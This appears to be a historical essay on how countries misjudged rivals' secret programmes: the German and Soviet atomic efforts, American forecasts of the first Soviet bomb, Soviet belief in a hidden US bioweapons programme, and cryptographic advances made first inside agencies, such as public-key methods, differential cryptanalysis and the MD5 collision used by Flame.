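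Heisenberg then tried the calculation aloud. If each split frees two neutrons that split two more nuclei, 80 rounds of doubling will split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in a kilogram. He thought that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between splits. He treated its path as a random walk, in which the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, and so arrived at a ball of uranium with a radius of 6 × √80, or about 54 centimetres. He said it would weigh about a ton. Hahn was puzzled, since Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kilograms would be enough. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that the ball would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry, and that the method was wrong. The ball only has to be large enough that the neutrons escaping through its surface are too few to stop the reaction, and the radius for that is very roughly the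 distance a neutron travels between splits. By this rule, Heisenberg's ball was about nine times too large in radius and about 700 times too heavy.

Even after they accepted that the bomb was real, the Germans went on judging the Allies by their own results. They had concentrated on building a reactor and assumed that they led the world in that work. On 7 August Weizsäcker read in a newspaper that the Allies could not yet control the energy. He took this to mean that the Allies had no reactor and that the German work would still be valuable. Compton's laboratory had started up a reactor in December 1942, and on 9 August the Americans dropped a bomb on Nagasaki that used plutonium made in reactors.

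German intelligence may have had the same blind spot. In February 1945 FBI director J. Edgar Hoover reported that Germany had radioed a list of questions to an agent, unaware that the FBI controlled him. It included a question about where the Americans made heavy water, which the Germans had designed their reactors to use. It contained nothing about enriching uranium, and whoever wrote it did not realise that the huge American reactors used carbon instead of heavy water. Wellerstein thinks the questioner may only have wanted help with a German reactor. If he did want to find a bomb programme, he was looking for one like Germany's.

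The internees offered several reasons why the German effort had been so small. Paul Harteck, a chemist, said they could never have employed 56,000 workmen. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Kurt Diebner, who had led nuclear research for the army, said officials wanted immediate results. Weizsäcker said the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle, but Hahn told him he did not believe it. Max von Laue, another internee, recalled in 1959 that Weizsäcker had led the group in developing this version over meals, and that he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the scientists had convinced themselves that wartime Germany could not make a bomb, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated some technical difficulties.

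Historians still argue about the motives, but on either account Compton was wrong to count able physicists and assume that they were making an all-out attempt. Ord (2022) divides the requirements for a bomb into scientific, engineering and political ones, and a list of a country's physicists is mainly evidence about whether it can meet the scientific ones.

That same night Wirtz and Weizsäcker discussed how long the Soviet Union would need, and agreed on at least ten years. Heisenberg was less dismissive. He told Hahn that the Russians had good men such as the physicist Lev Landau, and that "there is not much to it if you know the fission." Hahn answered that the Americans and British were vastly better at separating isotopes. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, so most of those who gave an opinion had underestimated a second rival within hours of learning that they had underestimated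 the first.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

At Farm Hall, Hahn remarked that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. The Germans could have noticed this at any time in the previous five years. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed it in 1942 and inferred that the research had become secret.

Flyorov could judge the silence by the response to his own work, which was better evidence than a general impression. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, without a neutron from outside. Other physicists should at least have cited this result, but nobody did. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flyorov was serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army when he got hold of some recent foreign journals and saw that nuclear papers had vanished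 altogether. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and keeping their results secret. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume research and build a bomb, and to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would direct the Soviet project.

Missing papers may have misled Germany's leading gas chemist about American nerve gas, but Flyorov had better reason to draw a conclusion from the missing papers on fission. Fission had been one of the liveliest subjects in physics, and he knew of a particular result that people in the field could not easily ignore. Even so, the silence showed only that Western physicists thought the subject worth hiding. By Hahn's dating, the silence began well before the Manhattan Project, so Flyorov's conclusion would have been premature in 1940. It was true by 1942, when the Americans were moving from research to production.

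Flyorov had found evidence that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, while Compton had only assumed that his rival was. But Flyorov could not infer from this evidence how close the Americans were to succeeding.

He was right, but the Soviet Union did not begin a comparable effort. Stalin started a small project in late 1942 or early 1943, after urging from his own scientists and reports from his spies. In September 1944 Kurchatov was still pleading for more support in a letter to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief.

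### American estimates of the first Soviet bomb

Before the war ended, Americans were asking how long they would be the only ones with the bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who organised American wartime science, sat on the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. After meeting industrialists on 1 June 1945, the committee felt surer that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production facilities, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. According to a 1945 memorandum in the U.S. State Department's files, the Russians would need four to twenty years to build a bomb without help.

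Groves knew more about the Manhattan Project than anyone else, yet in three months he gave three different estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects these along with physicists' guesses, and Steury and Burr (2009) trace the intelligence agencies' estimates. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

| When made | By whom | First Soviet bomb expected |
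|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Interim Committee, including Bush and Conant | 1948 to 1955, if the lead in factories meant the same lead in bombs |
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | 1950 to 1965 |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
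| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | about 1951 |
| October 1946 | CIA | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Several agencies jointly | most probably mid-1953, with mid-1951 the earliest if the Soviets used only one method of making bomb fuel |

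Only the Interim Committee's range comfortably includes the actual test date, partly because it spans seven years. The CIA's estimates got worse as analysts worked on them. In 1946 the analysts gave only a range, which began a few months after the actual test, and later they put more and more weight on 1953.

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) told President Truman that analysts still had to project the Soviet programme from American, British and Canadian experience. In June 1947 they had believed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the American one of December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed that the Soviets would proceed from there at the American pace. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that first reactor to their first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute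 lower limit for the first Soviet test.

The American pace was a reasonable guess at the fastest possible one. Gordin notes that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. The weak point was the analysts' starting date. If the Soviets had reached the pilot stage in January 1947, five months before the report, the same arithmetic would have given August 1949.

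The later date of 1953 was based mainly on American analysts' belief that the Soviets had too little uranium of their own. Groves's agents had bought up ore, chiefly from the Belgian Congo, and controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply. The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, but hardly anyone had reason to look for uranium before the war, when it was used mainly as a yellow pigment. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

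The CIA had evidence that should have corrected this. An engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts saw that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because the known Soviet uranium reserves could not supply them. Wartime aerial photographs also supported the engineer's figures, so the analysts were rejecting good direct evidence in favor of an assumption, as intelligence services had done before the surprise attacks Ben-Zvi studied.

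Physicists generally made better estimates than Groves. Many had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos. Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years. Bethe and Seitz compared several countries by motive, scientific talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium, and estimated five years. Compton and Oppenheimer were exceptions. In 1948 Compton, who had once expected German bombs within a year, said he would not be surprised if the Soviets had none before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote that year that they would not have one "for a long time to come", and later called this a bad guess.

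Groves thought little of Soviet engineers, and he doubted that a ruined economy could build a nuclear industry, which he knew to be the hard part. Gordin thinks Groves identified the obstacles correctly. The shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry did slow the Soviets more than the physics did. But Groves had asked what such an economy could manage under normal circumstances, and Stalin was able to force it towards a bomb at the expense of hungry civilians. An estimate based on talent would have treated Germany and the Soviet Union alike, since both had first-rate physicists, but Germany made a small effort and the Soviet Union made an enormous one despite having a poorer industrial base than the United States.

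Some of the guesses are also hard to score. Gordin points out that forecasters rarely said whether "having the bomb" meant understanding the design, running a reactor, testing a weapon or owning a stockpile. Many predicted "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1948, when it meant 1953. Their agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because they had different reasons for the number and sometimes meant different events.

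In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the atomic bomb had long ceased to be a secret, a claim that was useful to the Soviets whether or not it was true. When they did test a bomb, they did not announce it, because they did not want to spur the Americans on. On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. This caused the American detection system's 112th alarm. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier CIA analysts had issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only a few months. That was roughly true of the CIA's earliest possible date, but its most probable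 date was almost four years too late.

### What the Soviet Union learned from the Americans

Spies gave the Soviets much of their information about the American design. The best known is Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another, an engineer named Oscar Seborer, who passed on information from Los Alamos between 1944 and 1946 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). Burr, following the historian David Holloway, estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, close to what Bethe and Seitz had predicted and within the CIA's first range. Those forecasts may therefore have been better judgments of Soviet ability than the dates alone suggest. The CIA believed until at least 1950 that the spying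 had not helped the Soviets.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945), its official account of the project. The report introduced the public to the engineering and production behind the bomb. Soviet translators produced a careful Russian version and even noted small differences between editions of the original. Steury lists published information among the things the CIA's American timetable left out, but nobody seems to have quantified its effect. The book's own contribution is hard to measure because spies had already sent more detailed material. It may have been most useful as a check on the spies' reports, since the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both.

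The Soviets also had help that did not depend on American secrets. German specialists under Nikolaus Riehl were producing uranium metal near Moscow by 1946, and Soviet trains had brought ore from the mines at Joachimstal in Czechoslovakia.

How much time the Soviets saved by knowing that a bomb worked is harder to estimate. Steury calls the advantage "incalculable", and R. V. Jones considered it as valuable as anything a spy could have supplied. The Soviet record offers some support for this view. Stalin had Flyorov's warning and his agents' reports for about three years but kept the project small. He ordered an all-out effort in 1945, after the Americans had used the bomb. Espionage shortened the work, but it had not led him to fund the project on that scale. The comparison is confounded, though, because the war ended in the same weeks, which freed men and factories, and because Hiroshima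 showed that lacking a bomb was dangerous as well as that building one was possible.

The American timetable was also a poor guide for the CIA because the Americans had spent part of their time and money finding out whether a bomb could be made at all. They had also pursued several methods at once, not knowing which would succeed. A country that starts after a successful demonstration already knows that a bomb is possible, and it can learn much about which methods work from good spies or a published account.

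At dinner on 6 August 1945, while he still doubted the news of the bomb, Weizsäcker said that if the bomb was easy to build and the Allies knew it, they would also know that the Germans would soon find out how to build it if they kept working. Heisenberg accepted that evening that somebody had built a bomb, and on 14 August he outlined a proper calculation of its size to his fellow internees. Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that he had done one during the war.

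## The Soviet belief in a hidden American biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons, but the United States could not easily prove that it had given them up. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and cancer researchers took over most of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the old programme. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The British draft of the treaty had also banned research and provided for inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) recounts that American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, so neither country could use the treaty to check on the other.

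At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. For the next twenty years, the KGB told the programme's scientists that the Americans were secretly doing the same, but Soviet intelligence never identified a site. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed many of these scientists for their 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, conclude that the American programme had in fact ended.

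### Biopreparat

In 1973 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical agency. It made vaccines and antibiotics, but its main job was to develop germ weapons for the army, partly through genetic engineering. Its first deputy chief, Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States in 1992 and changed his name to Ken Alibek. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Biopreparat had about 40 facilities and 30,000 employees, roughly half the workforce of the whole Soviet programme.

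By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them, according to Leitenberg, and reserve plants could start making thousands of tons within a year of an order. The weapons in stock still contained ordinary strains, and the bombers meant to carry them could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. Alibek says that in 1988 planners wanted to put anthrax on long-range missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviets had such a warhead. This lack of evidence is a reason for some caution, because much of what follows depends on Alibek's word.

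Biopreparat's cover story for local people was that an institute did civilian work, and for many employees it was that the institute worked on defence against germ weapons. Only 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, had the clearance to know that the work was offensive, according to University of Maryland slides (2013) on the 2012 history. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that outsiders learned the full scale of the programme only after two senior scientists defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected first, in 1989, followed by Alibek. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

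### What the insiders believed

In 1975 Alibek, a newly commissioned army doctor, reported for work at a Biopreparat plant. A KGB officer told him that a treaty banned biological weapons, that both countries had signed it, and that "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek answered that he believed it too, and he says he meant it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all the former weapons scientists interviewed for it had attended similar briefings. Some had thought the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. The KGB never showed them any evidence, according to the University of Maryland slides.

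In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, also visited American laboratories that were changing over to cancer research, and complained that his tour was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so he saw a building much as the army had left it, and it would have looked the same whether or not the Americans meant what they said.

By 1990 Alibek had begun to suspect that the American programme was smaller than he had heard. The Americans wanted to inspect Soviet sites and did not seem worried that the Soviets would ask for the same in return. He asked two generals, one from the KGB and one from the GRU (military intelligence), for the name of every American facility created in the past twenty years, along with its commanders, germs and tests. A few weeks later they named only Plum Island, an animal quarantine station near New York, and a site in Illinois that the Americans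 had abandoned in the 1950s. He already knew about both. Alibek was shaken, but he still found it "impossible to believe" that the Americans had no active programme.

### Good and bad grounds

The belief had some basis, since the United States had run a large biological weapons programme from 1943 to 1969. Alibek later compared notes with Bill Patrick, who had run weapons development at Fort Detrick, and found that the two countries had experimented with the same germs, sometimes less than a year apart. So for more than twenty years, a Soviet scientist who assumed that the Americans were doing the same work as he was would often have been right. After 1969 an army medical institute remained at Fort Detrick to work on defences, and Patrick was one of the former weapons scientists who joined it. Defensive research uses many of the same germs and much of the same equipment as weapons research.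 Alibek and his colleagues concluded that the institute, "like Biopreparat, hid its real purpose from the world".

Some of the reasoning was mirror imaging. Zilinskas thinks that Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who persuaded the Soviet leadership to expand its biological weapons programme, probably argued that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to create new germs. American scientists led the field and certainly had the means to do this, but the argument wrongly assumed that their government was trying to.

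American intelligence also deliberately gave the Soviets false grounds for their belief, through two operations that are easy to confuse. Operation Shocker, which the FBI and the army ran from 1964, was about chemical weapons, although a few of its documents dealt with botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that counts as a biological weapon. The second operation was about biological weapons and used several channels, including Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer the Americans had recruited. At first it misled the Soviets about which germs the Americans had chosen. After Nixon's announcement, it added the claim that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive programme.

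The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year. It is unclear whether anyone sent a final message to retract the false claims. If the messages just stopped, the Soviets had no reason to think the earlier ones were false. In his article *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

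The effect of the deception is uncertain. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the 2012 history suggests that Soviet officials made more anthrax because they falsely believed the Americans were doing so. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the history as also saying that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. These views are compatible if Soviet leaders had other reasons to expand and the deception only influenced how much anthrax they made.

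Leitenberg points out that the American messages never appear in the Central Committee papers he obtained. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so a spy's report from 1970 might well not appear in them. Nobody he interviewed had heard of the messages either. The interviews are better evidence, but even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership had reached its decision.

### The visits of 1991

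After Pasechnik defected, the American, British and Soviet governments agreed to exchange visits. The Americans and British came first, in January 1991, and Alibek helped plan how to deceive them. The bus driver drove slowly, and institute directors gave long speeches and served plenty of drink. They also warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend weeks in quarantine, although staff had just disinfected those laboratories. At one institute a guide said the light in a dark room was broken. Chris Davis, the leader of the British group, used a flashlight and saw dents in the wall that explosives had made. The guide said the builders' hammers had made them. In Leningrad the visitors asked about a large milling machine left over from Pasechnik's work, and the deputy director said it was for milling salt.

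In December, thirteen Soviet visitors went to four American sites. Before the trip, a GRU officer showed them satellite photographs of a round building at Fort Detrick that looked like a test chamber, and of what he took to be weapons containers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Alibek's superior, Yuri Kalinin, told a team member, Grigory Shcherbakov, to come back with evidence of American weapons, "whatever you see there". Shcherbakov told Alibek about this instruction.

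At Fort Detrick, the American scientists' friendliness made Alibek more suspicious. When the visitors insisted on seeing the round building, they found a heap of grey powder, which their hosts said was salt for icy roads. Colonel Nikifor Vasiliev, who led the military members of the team, tasted it and confirmed that it was. In a laboratory, another officer climbed on a bench and began removing ceiling tiles.

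Dugway Proving Ground in Utah looked more like a weapons site. Its layout resembled part of a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan, and it had thick-walled buildings of the kind used to store explosives. But the visitors saw no animals or cages, and the doors were rusty. Lev Sandakchiev, the director of Vector, said the Americans were doing nothing there. Vasiliev called the trip "eyewash". Alibek wavered, thinking the Americans might be better at hiding evidence than he had expected.

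He made up his mind at Pine Bluff, where dust covered the floor around the old waste tanks and biologists were doing transplant research in a building where workers had once filled bomblets with germs. The military members still disagreed. One of them, a colonel named Zukov, stopped the bus so he could climb a water tower and check that it really was a water tower.

Alibek could also miss real military connections. He saw none at the last stop, the Salk vaccine centre in Pennsylvania. But the army had been paying the Salk Institute since 1978 to develop vaccines against germ warfare, according to *Biological Warfare* (1991), a report that congressional auditors at the GAO issued that same month. This was legal defensive work, but Vasiliev could have presented it as evidence of a weapons programme.

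Back in Moscow, the team produced a ten-page report. Kalinin and Shcherbakov attached a summary claiming that the team's observations proved the Americans still had a weapons programme. The army added a recommendation to continue offensive research, and all of it went to the Kremlin. Alibek, who thought nothing the team had seen could support the summary, resigned from Biopreparat. He is the only source for the other members' opinions, and he had long been at odds with Kalinin.

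### Belief or excuse

Perhaps the officials never believed in the American programme and only needed a justification for their own. Kalinin's instruction to Shcherbakov, if Alibek reports it correctly, is good evidence of this, because someone trying to find out what the Americans were doing would not decide on the answer beforehand. The officials also had other motives. Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology, and reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines but that one weapon would get full support. The Soviet Union did not need an American programme to want its own, since it had started its germ weapons programme in 1928, when hardly any other country had one.

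Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and GRU must have known that the Americans had ended their programme, and Alibek came to think so too. Both infer this from how good Soviet intelligence was, and neither has a document or a confession to support it. Alibek adds that in 1990 the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, was willing to give up the Soviet production lines. But he also reports that one of Kryuchkov's arguments was that this would force the Americans to open up their biological warfare facilities. That argument makes little sense unless Kryuchkov thought, or expected Gorbachev to think, that the Americans had such facilities.

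Secret papers are better evidence of belief than briefings, because they are not written to motivate junior staff. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary for defence industry, described the Soviet programme to Gorbachev in a secret memorandum and added that the Americans were doing the same. The memorandum is still weak evidence, because it contained other falsehoods and military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev.

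The best evidence that the belief was sincere is that some people looked for the American programme when they could have just asserted that it existed. Alibek asked the generals for facts in private, and they brought him old files when they could have invented a secret site. Zukov climbed the tower while Americans laughed. These men seem to have believed what they had heard for years. Among those who told them, some probably believed it and others found it useful, but the surviving evidence does not show how many there were of each.

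### Why finding nothing changed so little

Finding nothing is strong evidence against a secret programme only if a search would probably have exposed a real one. Suppose a visitor initially puts the chance of a hidden programme at 50 per cent, and thinks a tour would expose it with probability *d*. If he finds nothing, the chance falls to (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). That is about 9 per cent if *d* is 90 per cent, but about 47 per cent if *d* is 10 per cent. So a visitor who thinks his hosts are excellent at hiding things will learn almost nothing from an empty building. But he has no reason to become more confident that the programme exists, as Kalinin did in his summary.

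People who hide a programme of their own are likely to set *d* too low. Alibek had directed Biopreparat's concealment since 1988 and knew how to hide a programme. After the January visits, Biopreparat claimed a kind of victory because the Americans and British could prove nothing. It could instead have learned how hard it was to hide a large programme from people walking through it, even on a tour the Soviets controlled. The visitors had noticed the dents and the milling machine within days, and Davis had told Alibek over dinner that they did not believe a word.

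It would probably have been harder still in the United States, where auditors published a report on the army's vaccine contracts the same month as the Soviet visit. The visitors themselves had also asked to see these four sites. A rusty door or a dusty floor is better evidence than finding nothing, because it shows that nobody has used the place for years.

Alibek conceded that there might have been secret work at other sites. That is reasonable, but one could say the same after any search. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet story was that the Americans had closed their government laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, and Russian officials still tell it. There are thousands of such places, too many for any delegation to visit. Anyone who claims that a rival is hiding something, whether germ weapons in American universities or China's best AI models, should therefore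 say in advance what finding would count against the claim.

American and British officials also refused to believe Soviet denials, and they were right. They had testimony from a former head of one of the institutes, and at Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis used a map to find the building with the test chamber. The Soviet delegation followed the photographs the GRU had shown it to a shed full of road salt.

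## Cryptography that secret agencies discovered first

The Soviet scientists believed in a hidden American weapons programme that no longer existed. In cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, outsiders have long similarly suspected that the big intelligence agencies discovered everything years earlier and kept quiet. They have sometimes been right. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, found public-key cryptography before American academics did. IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers long before anyone published it. A third apparent case, the spy program Flame, supports the suspicion much less.

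### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, a secret number that both scrambles and unscrambles the text. They couldn't send the key over the line they were trying to protect, so governments sent it by courier. A group of *n* people needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys for every pair to write privately, or 499,500 keys for a thousand people.

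In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key and keeps a second key private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to her, and only the private key can decrypt it. She can also sign a message with her private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.

A related method, key exchange, lets two people agree on a secret while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly choose the numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8, and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, and sends the remainder, 5. Alice then raises 5 to the power 3, Bob raises 8 to the power 4, and both get a remainder of 4, which is their shared secret. To find it, the eavesdropper must work back from 8 or 5 to one of the secret powers. That is easy here, but nobody knows a fast way to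 do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

James Ellis of GCHQ showed in January 1970 that public-key encryption, which he called non-secret encryption, was possible. In a classified history quoted in the journalist Duncan Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Ellis wrote that the idea came to him "in bed one night" and the proof took a few minutes. But his scheme needed impractically large tables (Schneier, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, 1998). In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had just joined GCHQ from Cambridge, found a practical method. It relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Two months later Malcolm Williamson proposed another method.

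None of this was public when Whitfield Diffie thought of public-key encryption and digital signatures in May 1975. His collaborator Martin Hellman found key exchange in May 1976, and in April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. These dates come from van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*. GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

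Williamson's priority is less clear than the other two men's. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described a working scheme, but according to van Oorschot, Williamson first described the exact key exchange in a report of August 1976, two months after Diffie had presented it at a conference. Ellis said that Williamson had thought of it long before he wrote it up, so Williamson's priority for the exact method depends largely on Ellis's word.

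GCHQ did not think of digital signatures, which were what some American engineers needed most. As soon as signatures appeared in the open literature, weapons designers saw that they could use them to verify arms treaties. Campbell reports that one leading designer first read of the idea in *Scientific American*. By 1986, RSA was running in American monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

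GCHQ also did not turn its lead into a working system. Cocks recalled in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency thought hard about using his method and decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) admitted that he doubted "the whole theory" because he had no proof that his method was secure, and he wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. An academic could have asked anyone in the world, so secrecy probably shortened GCHQ's lead as well as hiding it.

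Schneier seems too harsh when he argues that the British never understood what they had. He reasons that armies distribute keys through the chain of command and rarely need to talk securely to strangers. But Williamson opens his 1974 paper by pointing out that sender and receiver would not have to share key lists, and Cocks remembered that Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys.

Insiders also had to judge what outsiders knew. In July 1976 Ellis wrote that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their abstract scheme work, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre. But the pair had already presented key exchange in public, although nobody outside the agencies had a practical method for public-key encryption until RSA. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried about outsiders discovering ideas "which formerly were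 known (as we suppose) only to us". He was right to add "as we suppose", because the agency could not read outsiders' work until they published it.

Diffie learned something of the British work around 1980. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, had claimed in a speech that his agency discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has verified this, and an October 1976 NSA memo traces the key idea to Williamson's paper, so Inman may have been counting a British discovery as American. In 1982, Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, to which Ellis replied, "that is what you did."

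### Differential cryptanalysis

An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round combines message bits with key bits by XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, and then feeds the result into eight lookup tables called S-boxes. Each S-box turns six bits into four.

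An attacker who tries to follow one message through the rounds gets lost at once, because he doesn't know the key bits. In differential cryptanalysis he follows two messages and looks only at where they differ. Both mix with the same key bits *k*, so the key cancels out:

(*a* XOR *k*) XOR (*b* XOR *k*) = *a* XOR *b*

The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing either input. Given that input difference, some output differences are more likely than others. For one input difference in DES, 8 of the 32 pairs lead to the same output difference, whereas an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give two. The attacker chains likely differences across the rounds, gets someone with the key to encrypt a huge number of suitable pairs, and looks for a pair whose outputs differ as predicted. From that pair he can deduce bits of the key.

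Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on differential cryptanalysis in Israel in 1988 and published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* reported that an eight-round version of DES could be broken in a few minutes on a personal computer, and that versions with up to fifteen rounds could be broken faster than by trying every key. The full cipher resisted the attack surprisingly well, and small changes made it much weaker, which strongly suggested that its designers had known of the attack. Nobody could have added this resistance after the method was published, because the S-boxes had been public since the 1970s.

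Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They chose S-boxes in which no output difference could come from more than 8 of the 32 input pairs that share a given difference, so each S-box a pattern of differences passes through multiplies its probability by at most a quarter. They also arranged the wiring so that a pattern has to pass through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes a round. That makes about 19 S-boxes over twelve rounds, which reduces the probability to about one in 275 billion at most. Biham and Shamir's later attack on the full cipher needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith reasonably considered infeasible.

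After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules for DES secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened America's lead over other countries. The rules made the cipher strong, but the secrecy led many people to suspect that DES contained a trapdoor.

Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, though the S-boxes support his account. His account also complicates the idea that agencies were far ahead of everyone else, because IBM seems to have found the technique itself. That would put a private company level with the NSA, at least on this point, while academics knew nothing about the technique.

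### Flame

A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 128 bits long for the hash function MD5. Software that signs a document usually signs only the fingerprint. Anyone who can make a harmless document and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, can therefore get the first signed and attach the signature to the second.

In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced the first full MD5 collisions, but the two messages could differ only in random-looking blocks. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed that limit with a "chosen-prefix" attack, which starts from any two beginnings and adds blocks that make the fingerprints match. In 2008 they and others used it to forge a certificate authority, one of the bodies that vouch for websites. They published the code in June 2009.

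Security researchers discovered Flame in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update. In February 2010, its makers had apparently used a chosen-prefix collision to create two certificates with the same fingerprint, an innocent-looking one that a Microsoft licensing service signed and another that could sign software. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, described Flame as a joint American and Israeli project.

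Stevens at first assumed that the makers had used his own attack, according to CWI, the Amsterdam research institute where he worked. He then rebuilt the missing half of the collision from the surviving certificate and found an unpublished variant. He said designing it had required "world-class cryptanalysis" and thought its makers might well have started before his code came out.

Flame's makers attacked MD5 with a different method from the one academics had already published. This looked like another secret lead until researchers worked out how much computation it needed. Fillinger and Stevens estimate in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that the closest match to Flame's attack needed about 2^49.3 MD5 computations, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. The published attack needed about 2^44.55, or 27 times fewer. Even with the best possible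 settings, Flame's method would have needed about four times as much work as the published one. Fillinger and Stevens found "no indications at all of superior techniques".

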